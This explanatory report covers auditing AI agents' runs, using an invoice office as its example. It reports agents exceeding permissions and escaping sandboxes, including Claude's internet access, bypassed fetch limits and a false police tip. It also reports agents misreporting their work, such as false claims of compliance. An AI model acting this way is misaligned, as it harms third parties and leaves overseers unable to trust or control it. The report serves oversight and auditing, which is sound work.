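Warnings raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two that had done best unaided. Forced endings left three models with lower scores than they had unaided, since a model cannot recover from a mistake once its run is over. Stopping halfway can also do damage in an office. If the software ends the run after the agent has paid an invoice but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the company could pay the supplier twice.

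These rules can also check part of an answer's provenance. In a separate experiment, three models answered questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 collections of Python code. The rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in something the model had retrieved. Under ordinary instructions, about half of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct, but none of the correct ones passed the rule, apparently because the model relied on its training. When told to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the larger models passed more often, but mostly by refusing. A refusal passes automatically because it contains no names to check. Similarly, an invoice agent that never paid anybody would pass a rule that every account number must come from the supplier file.

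Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average score on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. It also improved on types of procedure that had no counterpart in the training. An agent trained against a set of rules will probably do well on those rules, so a high score gives an auditor less evidence of how it behaves where no rule exists. The auditor could therefore withhold a few rules from the developers.

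The benchmark used artificial tools, so its figures may not closely match those from an office with ambiguous emails and software that sometimes fails. In practice, experts would have to write the rules, and the study did not examine what happens when they get one wrong.

### What earlier runs can predict

Alignments and temporal rules both start from the written procedure, whereas *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the traces and models what usually happens next. Its automaton is the kind of arrow diagram that simple process discovery produces, with one state for each activity plus a starting state. On 12 public datasets of agent traces, the diagrams had 7 to 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

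Knowing whether a new run fits the diagram turned out to be almost no help in predicting whether the run will succeed. The invoice example shows why. 20 earlier runs went straight from the bank check to payment, so the diagram contains that arrow, and the next run that skips approval fits perfectly.

Failure is much easier to predict from how unusual each step is. The researchers measure surprise as the negative base-2 logarithm of a step's probability. If approval follows the bank check 98% of the time and payment follows it 2% of the time, approval has a surprise of about 0.03 bits and payment about 5.6 bits. They trained a classifier on such measures, together with details like the number of errors at each state. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one was 0.94 on simulated telecom support tasks and 0.80 on a coding agent's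 runs, where guessing would give 0.5. Training required labels showing which past runs had failed, and an invoice office would label a run with an undetected fraud as a success.

They also tried to spot failing runs early. A simple monitor for the coding agent achieved an F1 score of 0.904 after seeing about a third of the run on average. Because 84% of the runs failed, a monitor that flagged every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914. Ranking runs by risk a quarter of the way through predicted failure only weakly, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

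Skipped steps, which would include a skipped approval, were the hardest changes for the automata to detect. When Cho and colleagues altered real traces by replacing, inserting or swapping a step, the automata rejected at least 77% of the altered traces on every dataset. The rate fell as low as 61% when they deleted a step.

The researchers also found that, on a set of customer service tasks, one automaton built from the runs of four language models fitted each model's runs perfectly. They conclude that the tools and instructions shape the order of steps more than the model does. So after the invoice office replaces its model, the traces may look the same even if the new model is more easily persuaded by a friendly email.

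### How many runs an auditor needs

A single run is a poor guide to what an agent will do, because the same input can lead to different steps. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, demonstrated this at IBM with a calculator made of three agents. One split up expressions, one did the arithmetic with tools, and a manager, instructed not to call tools itself, delegated the work. The researchers had the system calculate 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 in 290 runs and combined the traces into one event log.

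In most of the runs, the manager did arithmetic that it should have delegated. The researchers could see this because they labelled each activity with the name of the agent as well as the tool. A log of tool names alone would have shown the additions and divisions, but not that the wrong agent was doing them. Similarly, if an invoice office's log recorded "Approve" without the approver, an agent approving its own payments would look the same as a manager approving them.

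The log also showed that, more rarely, the calculating agent used a tool for parentheses when the original expression had none, because the model had added some.

The team first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called some. The team then tightened the wording of both the task and the manager's role, and in the new runs only the calculating agent used the tools. The team used the same comparison of logs to find the fault, to see that the first fix was incomplete, and to check the second. This was a toy system with one input and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the share of runs in which the manager overstepped is weak evidence about other agents.

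The paper includes a rule for how many runs it takes to see a rare path, which rests on the same reasoning as the estimate for an observer who watches 60 invoices. If an agent takes a path with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% sure of seeing the path at least once, an auditor needs enough runs that

(1 − *p*)^*n* < 0.05

For a path that the agent takes in 1% of runs, *n* must be at least 299, so the calculator's 290 runs are nine too few. For a path taken once in 1,000 runs, the auditor needs 2,995 runs.

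A run counts toward the total only if it could have taken the path. One of the calculator's branching points occurred in 122 of the 290 runs, and Fournier and colleagues estimated that they would need 418 more runs of the whole system to be confident of seeing a 1% path there. The invoice agent would need far more runs. If one invoice in 200 has new bank details and the agent mishandles 1% of those, the office would have to process nearly 60,000 invoices to get 299 relevant ones.

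Creating 299 test invoices with new bank details is quicker. They should vary in amount, supplier and wording, since 299 copies of one email would show only how the agent's behavior varies on that email. The count starts again whenever the office changes the model or the instructions. An auditor can tell when that happened only if the log records the version of each.

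## Judging the result as well as the steps

An auditor can compare every run with the procedure and still not know whether the company paid the right people. Finding that out takes a separate check of the results, and a run can pass one check and fail the other.

### Four outcomes

| Procedure | Result | Invoice example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Good | The agent completes all five steps and pays a genuine bill | None needed |
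| Broken | Good (corrupt success) | The agent skips the match with the purchase order, but the bill happens to be genuine | Conformance checking |
| Followed | Bad (compliant failure) | A fraudster's account is already in the supplier file, so every step passes and the fraudster gets the money | Asking the real supplier whether the money arrived |
| Broken | Bad | The agent skips the match and pays for goods that nobody ordered | Either check |

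Corrupt success and compliant failure need different repairs. In the corrupt success, the agent ignored a sound rule, so the office should change the agent or have the payment system refuse any invoice without a matching order. In the compliant failure, the agent did what its instructions required. Making it more obedient would make it more likely to pay the next fraudster, so the office has to change the rule, as it did when it added Ana Ruiz's phone call. Li and Zhao note that organizations may instead blame such errors on a model's lack of common sense.

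Somebody has to review the case before choosing a repair, because an agent can complete every step and still do one badly. If it matched an invoice to the wrong open order because the amounts were the same, the rule may not need changing. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, tasks built from nested loops produced high compliance scores but many wrong answers.

Some runs look compliant only because each check covers too little. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still violate the overall policy. Suppose bills of $10,000 or more need a manager's approval. An invoice for $9,500 passes the check, and the supplier then adds $1,000 for freight. The company pays $10,500 without approval, though no component has failed. According to the paper, the right repair depends on where the protected quantity changes. In this example, the company should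 check the amount after the last step that can raise it.

Checking results requires evidence from outside the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims a result it did not reach, and reports that language models acting as judges systematically miss such runs. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had complied, often citing the sections it had violated. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of observed failures on airline tasks were silent and left the database wrong. An invoice office should therefore compare its payments with suppliers' statements of account rather than rely on the agent's closing summary.

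### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), three researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, introduced the term "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They used τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent with a written policy talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a database. In the airline tasks, the agent books, changes and cancels flights. In the retail tasks, it handles orders, returns and exchanges. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times.

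The benchmark's own score depends mainly on the final state, so the researchers added four comparisons. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight, and the policy makes rebooking free within 24 hours and charges $50 otherwise. The agent's statements must match the data it has read, so it cannot quote a $150 fare if the booking system shows $200. Its statements must also match the policy, so it cannot invent a different fee. Its actions must match the policy too; for example, it must wait for the customer's agreement before changing the booking. Finally, its statements must match its actions, so it cannot say the change was free after charging $50. Two more checks covered whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. Failing any of the six checks disqualified the run.

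| Model | Tasks | Reported success | Success without violations | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

A shop choosing by reported success would have preferred Mistral to Kimi, but the order reverses when the corrupt runs are excluded. Consistency fell even more with those runs excluded. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

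Individual cases show what the benchmark's score missed. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, and then wrote "Gold member" in its handover note to a human colleague. It got full marks because it left the database unchanged, as the answer key required. Kimi moved a passenger to the correct flights but gave the departure time of one as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. Mistral charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69.

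Each model also had its own pattern of errors. GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions or making decisions that the policy did not allow, Kimi's was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was reporting false data. An office that replaces its model may therefore have to look for different violations.

GPT-5 was the judge for the semantic checks, including those on its own runs. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags on runs by GPT-5 and Kimi and 95% of those on runs by Mistral. In a separate random sample of 150 judgments, 89% were correct. Reading only flagged runs can reveal false alarms but not violations the judge missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. But the method disqualifies a run for one misleading sentence just as it does for an unauthorized refund. The researchers suggest weighting violations by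 risk instead.

### What a written policy can settle

The study could find many of these violations only because the airline and the shop had written policies. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that two of their comparisons require such a policy. Even with one, the method does not cover breaches of experts' unwritten norms. Before the invoice office made the phone call a written rule, a run that skipped the call and paid a genuine supplier would have counted as a clean success.

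Written standards also produced false failures. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. The agent refused this and two other forbidden changes, and offered a new booking at an accurate price, which the policy did allow. But the answer key treated any change to the database as a failure, so the agent would have scored zero if it had made the booking. It passed only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book.

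*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a follow-up on the same three models, found 15 ambiguities or gaps in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. For example, the airline's policy forbids changing the flights on its cheapest tickets but lets any passenger upgrade, and it does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Some runs tried this and others refused, and either reading is defensible. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a gap. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% at the rest, while the difference for the other two models was about five percentage points.

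No retail task was affected, because the shop's software closed both gaps. For instance, once an agent had modified an order, the software rejected further changes, so the policy's lack of clarity about them no longer mattered. The airline's software, according to its policy, did not check whether a customer qualified for a cancellation or compensation. Cao cautions that the airline's rules were also more complicated, so comparing the two sets of tasks cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of enforcement. Still, an auditor has reason to check a policy for gaps before counting an agent's violations of it.

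### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2025, and newer ones complete far more tasks. On WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks, the best agent of 2024 completed 43%. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused side effects in 1.9%.

Agents still produce many corrupt successes on harder tests. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations built from real cases in which patient advocates helped people obtain care, such as a new walker that one of two insurance plans had to pay for. At each action, software checks that the agent has permission, has confirmed the facts it relies on, and is not doing anything the case prohibits. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) failed at least one of these checks. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission.

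Another test, *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the invoice office and uses business procedures supplied by a payments company. It gave agents 50 long tasks, 789 documents (some out of date) and 601 business tools. Its checks covered approvals, cash reserves and prohibited side effects. In a third test, described in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately tempted agents by pairing each task's permitted route with a useful but unauthorized shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email.

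| Test | Model | Right result | Right result without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Cao, Zeng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 39.9% |

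Claude Opus 5 lost 29 points to violations in the patient cases and none in the payments tasks, where it had only one attempt at each. A model's rate of corrupt success therefore depends on what the work requires and which rules the test checks. The 39.9% in the last row measures how Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds to temptation, not how often it would overstep in an ordinary office. The violations were mostly avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks analyzed at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

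Unclear requests account for many of the unauthorized changes that agents make in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorized. For tasks with unambiguous requests, the share was 4.1%. When two emails fitted the user's description, models often forwarded one without asking, despite instructions to ask.

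The patient cases also provide some of the best evidence for writing down steps. When the researchers gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. But each route fitted only one case. All the agents could already read 15 general playbooks, which are closer to what an office would write, and they still often broke the rules.

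### How companies judge results

Many companies that sell AI products have no reliable way of measuring results. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 94 tasks from the work of seven companies and surveyed 27 companies affiliated with a startup accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. After a model update or a change of instructions, 63% of the surveyed companies had low confidence that the new version was better, and another 7.4% had none. The survey also found that 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. A third relied on people inspecting a few model examples, and 11.1% depended entirely on user complaints and comments after release.

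The researchers invited 50 companies and only 27 took part, so the 25.9% is just seven companies. Most of the 27 were young firms that make AI products, and an established company's accounts department may have better records of what went wrong. Still, an invoice office that buys an agent from such a firm shouldn't assume that the supplier has tested whether the agent pays bills more accurately after each update.

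### Whether better outcome measures would be enough

If companies measured results well, they might not need to check the steps at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the steps it takes, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

The advice is sound where a check demands one exact sequence. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that got full marks for its result, although the agent had not looked up the customer's details again after a cancellation. Skipping that step could have mattered if the cancellation had silently failed, but it hadn't. Checks on steps can be less rigid. Zhao and colleagues accept any order of actions that follows the business rules, and they tested their checks on alternative valid runs and deliberate violations.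 Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent includes a required step, verifying the customer's identity.

Results are a poor guide when the harm comes later. The passenger with the wrong departure time would have found out at the airport, and the airline would have paid for the false Gold membership only after a human colleague had read the note. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, and a later refund restores the balance. The final balance looks fine, but the company could not have met an urgent bill in between. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal after breaching a reserve this way. A more complete measure of results could include the balance at every moment, but that would require a record of the steps.

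Researchers seldom wait for such harms to appear. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents and found that only 5% measured anything over time.

The case for checking steps is even clearer when harms are rare. Suppose the invoice agent never asks for the phone call, one invoice in 200 has new bank details, and one such change in 100 is fraudulent. A perfect check of results would find, on average, one bad payment in every 20,000 invoices, and only after the money had gone. A check of steps would find a missing call in about one of every 200 invoices. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks, though it notes that mature agents may need more. But a harm that occurs in 1% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 runs.

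People sometimes disagree about whether a result was good. One task in Lu and colleagues' benchmark asks an agent to choose six of 24 job applicants for interview, and the agent passes if at least four of its six are on the reference shortlist. In such tasks, agents sometimes valued technical depth in one applicant and breadth of experience in another from the same batch. An employer might be satisfied with the shortlist, but a rejected applicant would have grounds to complain about how the agent chose it.

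Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer. A real airline that lost the fare difference might disagree. A better measure of the result would not resolve this dispute, because the two sides want different results, but a clear rule would at least establish what the agent should have done. τ³-bench is a later version of the airline test. Its maintainers tried to resolve such disputes one task at a time and reached opposite answers on two tasks that depend on the same gap in the upgrade policy. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

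## Making sure that someone reviews the records

These checks work only if someone carries them out and acts on the results. The closest precedent is the review of software robots. The robots follow fixed steps and their software can log each one, so a reviewer has much less to interpret than with an agent. Yet auditors who examined the robots at two US government agencies found that neither agency was carrying out the reviews its own policy required.

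### Three missing reviews

The US General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies. By December 2022 it had 119 active robots that copied data, filled in forms and sent emails. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), which belongs to the agency but audits it independently, examined whether the agency was following its own security rules for them. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) describes three reviews that the agency's policy required:

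| Required review | Purpose | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring of every robot | Alert managers if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to | The program never built it |
| Weekly log review by the robot's custodian, the employee who ran it | Find errors in the robot's logic or processing | Custodians never received access to the logs |
| Annual review of each robot | Decide whether the robot should stay in use | The program did not complete it |

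The version of the policy the auditors tested was in force from March 2020 to February 2023. A robot that ran throughout that time should have had about 150 weekly reviews. Any custodian who attempted one would have discovered the lack of access, so it seems unlikely that anyone was asking custodians for the results.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, four months after the audit began, the agency published a new version of the policy that omitted all three reviews.

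The managers' concern about the workload may have been reasonable. Weekly reviews of 119 robots come to 6,188 a year, which at 15 minutes each would take about 1,550 hours, or three quarters of a full-time job. But many custodians would have shared that work, at about 13 hours a year per robot, and there would have been only 119 annual reviews. The auditors objected mainly to how the agency made the change. When they pointed out requirements it was not meeting, the agency dropped them without first assessing what monitoring the robots needed.

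After the change, an auditor who judged the agency only by its own policy would have found no missed reviews, although nobody was reading more logs than before. GSA OIG could still criticize the agency because its auditors also used outside guidance, which recommended robust monitoring of robots.

The agency treated its system security plans in a similar way. Such a plan describes how an organization protects a computer system and which data flow in and out of it. The auditors chose 20 robots and read the plans for the 16 systems those robots used. The agency had not updated any of the 16 plans as its policy required. Seven did not mention robots, and ten omitted the special accounts that robots used to log in. Someone investigating an odd change in one of those systems might not have known that a robot could have made it. When the agency learned of this, it turned the requirement to update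 the plans into "suggested actions".

The agency was also slow to remove people's access to retired robots. Of the 56 custodians of 24 retired robots, 55 still had access after the 14 days the agency's rules allowed. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired robot that had handled sensitive personal data. The program also could not document when some custodians had lost access, because managers had requested the removals through informal channels.

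### The agency's reply

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, and that robots remained secure under the revised policy. It also said the 14-day rule set a deadline for notifying account managers, not for removing access. It conceded the point about security plans and promised to restore the requirement.

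The auditors replied that their remark about mass deletion was general background on the risks of robots, and they kept their finding. GSA had explained that a robot could not delete or overwrite data unless somebody had programmed it to, but a robot with a mistake in its program could still write the wrong value into thousands of records. The weekly log reviews were meant to catch such errors.

GSA OIG lists four of the seven recommendations as open. The four are to assess whether the agency's monitoring controls are well designed, to enforce its robot policy, and to carry out two checks of the existing security plans. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), all four were unfinished on March 31, 2026, more than three years after the agency deleted the reviews. GSA had by then moved the deadline from July 31, 2025, to August 31, 2026.

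### Savings that nobody had measured

An agency that does not review its robots' logs may not know how much work the robots do. GSA stated in its 2020 financial report that more than 70 robots were saving over 240,000 working hours a year. That is about 3,400 hours per robot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. In November 2023, its inspector general reported that the agency had no evidence for the claim. The agency had not checked the savings with the people who used the robots. The auditors therefore called the figure inaccurate and unreliable. The agency also had not tracked what each robot cost, so it couldn't tell whether the program saved money.

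The agency has since corrected this. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), published in June, concludes that the finance office took appropriate action and needs to do nothing more. The reviewers examined the office's documents and did limited testing of the new procedures. The review covers only the measurement of hours and costs, not the deleted security reviews, which were covered in the separate 2024 audit.

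Evaluators had already found a similar problem at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The department reported that 14 robots were in use in March 2022 and saved 13,644 hours a year. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) counted only seven robots and about 1,015 hours, 7% of the reported hours, after evaluators asked the offices that were supposed to be using them. Offices had abandoned two of the other robots without ever using them and had not yet started using three more. The department had counted the remaining two separately, although they ran as one process with a third.

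One robot accounted for 9,100 of the claimed hours. It was supposed to summarize reports for a financial audit, but it took about three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. Another was expected to save 2,100 hours a year by emailing survey forms, but the department cut some of the robot's functions during development and lowered the estimate to 24 hours. The evaluators' total of 1,015 hours is also an estimate, based on users' accounts rather than measurements, but the users knew whether they had a working robot.

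The robots' management software could have supplied better figures because it could store logs centrally, but nobody at HUD used that function. Neither the officials in charge nor the contractor who administered the system knew that it was not storing logs. The department's policy required staff to monitor the logs and assess each robot every year, but they did neither. A simple count of runs would have revealed the idle robots. HUD's technology office also did not know that employees were relying on a robot that ran in an environment meant only for testing. Another robot searched a database under a machine's identity instead of the user's, so the database's own records would not readily show which employee had requested a search.

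This was partly because only two federal employees managed the program, and both had other duties. HUD OIG recommended that the department store and monitor central logs, and the department did not dispute it.

HUD OIG had also cited GSA as an example of what robots could achieve. GSA had more than 100 robots, which saved an estimated 430,000 hours a year, though HUD OIG noted that it had not checked that figure. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general reported that the agency could not support its earlier claim of 240,000 hours.

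### A false tip to the police

AI developers keep detailed records of their agents' test runs, but a serious incident can go unnoticed in those records until somebody has a reason to search for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test environment. It later stated that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of what it did in such incidents, so anyone who opened the right runs could have seen it.

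The hard part is choosing which runs to review. Spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 runs would take one person about 11,750 hours, or nearly six working years. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three incidents, assuming each was a single run. At this scale, software has to search every run and select the ones that people should read.

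Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four further kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world effects.

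One of them began on July 18, when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

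Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted the form. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then to report it, so it doesn't measure how long the log went unread.

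The run could easily have looked like a success, because the agent had invented a task and completed it. A reviewer who read only failed runs, or only runs with error messages, would have skipped it. A list of every form agents had submitted to outside websites would have led a reviewer to it quickly. The invoice office could likewise list every payment, every changed supplier record and every message to an outsider, whether or not the run seemed to go well.

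*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations and changing how it trains its models. Removing access prevents this kind of accident in tests, but an invoice agent has to email and pay suppliers, so its office still needs someone to read the records. Anthropic also intends to publish reports of this kind more often, which gives its staff a regular reason to search its own records.

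### What the rules require

Some laws and professional standards only require an organization to keep records, while others also require it to review them. The EU's AI Act is mostly about keeping them. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems, and the organizations that use them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires the organizations using the systems to monitor how they operate and to assign competent people to oversee them. This implies some review, but none of the three articles sets how often anyone must review the logs.

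These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants but not paying suppliers, so the articles on logs would probably not bind the invoice office. If the office adopted the six-month minimum anyway, its logs might not last until its annual audit. It paid invoice 1057 in March, so it could delete the record by the middle of September, and an auditor who arrived in January would be unable to examine it.

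US federal rules are stricter about review. NIST's catalog of security controls, which the GSA auditors used as a criterion, requires agencies to log important events such as the removal of someone's access. A separate control, AU-6, requires them to review and analyze those logs at an interval they choose. GAO's internal control standards also call for managers to monitor whether their controls work. GSA and HUD were both subject to these rules, so requiring review does not guarantee that it happens.

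Standards on audit evidence apply to auditors, not to the office that keeps the logs. GSA OIG worked under government auditing standards, which require sufficient and appropriate evidence for every conclusion, so its auditors interviewed managers and watched demonstrations of the system before relying on the agency's data about who had access to its robots. The PCAOB's standard, AS 1105, similarly requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company gives them, or to test the controls over it. An auditor who wanted to sample the invoice agent's runs would first have to establish that the log contained all of them, for example by comparing it with the bank's list of payments.

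These standards do not require the invoice office to read its own logs. But if the office tells an auditor that a weekly review protects its accounts, the auditor will want evidence that the reviews took place, because the PCAOB does not accept an organization's answers alone as sufficient evidence.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside audits, but only at companies that develop AI or supply its hardware. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before they know what those standards contain. An auditor hired by the company that supplied the model would also have little reason to check how one customer's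 invoice agent had behaved.

### A routine for the invoice office

Since outside rules leave so much open, the office has to set its own schedule. Suppose it pays 12,000 invoices a year, or about 230 a week, and one in 200 has new bank details. A reasonable routine would be:

| Who reads | What they read | How often | Access they need | What shows that the review has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
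| Checking software | Every run, for missing approvals, missing phone calls and payments to unconfirmed accounts | Daily | The agent's log, the payment system and the supplier file | A day without a report, or a planted violation that raises no alert |
| Accounts supervisor | Every flagged run, every change of bank details and 20 other runs chosen at random | Weekly | Read-only access to complete traces and original emails | No record that the supervisor opened any traces that week, or a flagged run still open after two weeks |
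| Finance manager | Unresolved problems, refused payments, and the list of people who can confirm accounts or read logs | Monthly, and after any change to the model or procedure | The same records, plus the settings for permissions | An open problem with no dated decision |
| Independent auditor | A new sample of runs, including some that the supervisor passed, checked against bank and supplier records | Yearly | Direct access, so that the office does not select the records | A late report, or recommendations past their due dates |

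In a typical week, the supervisor would read one or two changes of bank details, the 20 random runs and whatever the software had flagged. At five minutes each, this would take around two hours. The random runs are there to find faults that no rule covers. If the agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of ordinary invoices, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one example within 15 weeks. Recognizing the mistake depends on knowing how the work is done, which people can forget once software does it for them.

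Ana Ruiz should not be the supervisor, because she makes the phone calls that the supervisor has to check. *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital* (Brás, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), a study of how organizations govern software robots, mentions this kind of separation of duties alongside mechanisms for auditing what the robots do. In its policy, GSA had asked custodians to review robots that they ran themselves. Custodians might well have noticed errors quickly, but a custodian who had caused an error would have had a reason to overlook it.

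The office should test everyone's access before the agent goes live. The supervisor could open one complete trace from a trial run, follow it from the incoming email to the payment, and find the entry in which Ruiz recorded the supplier's confirmation. This test would have shown on the first day that the custodians at GSA lacked access, and it would have shown that HUD had no central logs to read. The finance manager also needs to remove access when people change jobs and record the date.

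Several weeks without any findings may mean that the agent is working well or that the reviewers have stopped looking. To find out, the finance manager could plant a made-up run in the review queue once a month. The record would show the agent paying a new account without a phone call, but no real money would be involved. If the software raises no alert, somebody needs to repair it. Some planted runs should contain faults that the software cannot detect, such as a friendly email recorded as a confirmation, to test whether the supervisor reads the originals. These tests are especially important if the office uses a language model for the first reading, because such models often accept an agent's false claim of success.

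The log system's record of who opened which traces is better evidence of review than a signed checklist. A busy supervisor could sign the checklist without reading any traces, much as some nurses signed for medicines before giving them. Opening a trace doesn't prove that someone read it carefully, so the auditor should repeat some of the supervisor's reviews and compare the conclusions.

The office should be able to change parts of the routine that turn out to be too much work. If the supervisor can't keep up, for instance, the finance manager might reduce the random runs from 20 a week to ten. The office would then need 30 weeks instead of 15 to have the same chance of seeing a mistake that affects 1% of invoices. A senior person's approval of such a change is not enough protection, since GSA's chief information security officer had approved the policy that removed its three reviews. The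 manager should also write down the longer wait, the reason for the change and anything that will replace the lost reviews, and send this to the auditor before the change takes effect. The auditor can then judge each week by the rule that applied at the time, so a change made in June will not excuse reviews that the supervisor missed in May.

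## Looking for failures that leave no record

A weekly review can find only what the records contain. Suppose the invoice agent charges a van repair bill to the building budget. The agent matches the bill to the order, gets approval and pays the right supplier, so the trace looks normal. At the end of the month, an accountant in another office notices that building costs are too high and moves the bill to the van budget. The only record of the correction is one line in the general ledger, the company's main book of accounts, which the agent's reviewers have no reason to open.

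Other errors surface in a different department. If the agent pays a bill twice, the supplier may mention it to the buyer who places the orders, and the buyer may settle it with a discount on the next order without telling the invoice office.

Some failures never lead to a correction because nobody makes the check that used to catch them. The clerk might have heard from the warehouse staff that a delivery arrived broken, and held the bill. The staff don't chat with the agent, so the company pays for the broken goods and every record is in order.

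### Colleagues who repair the work

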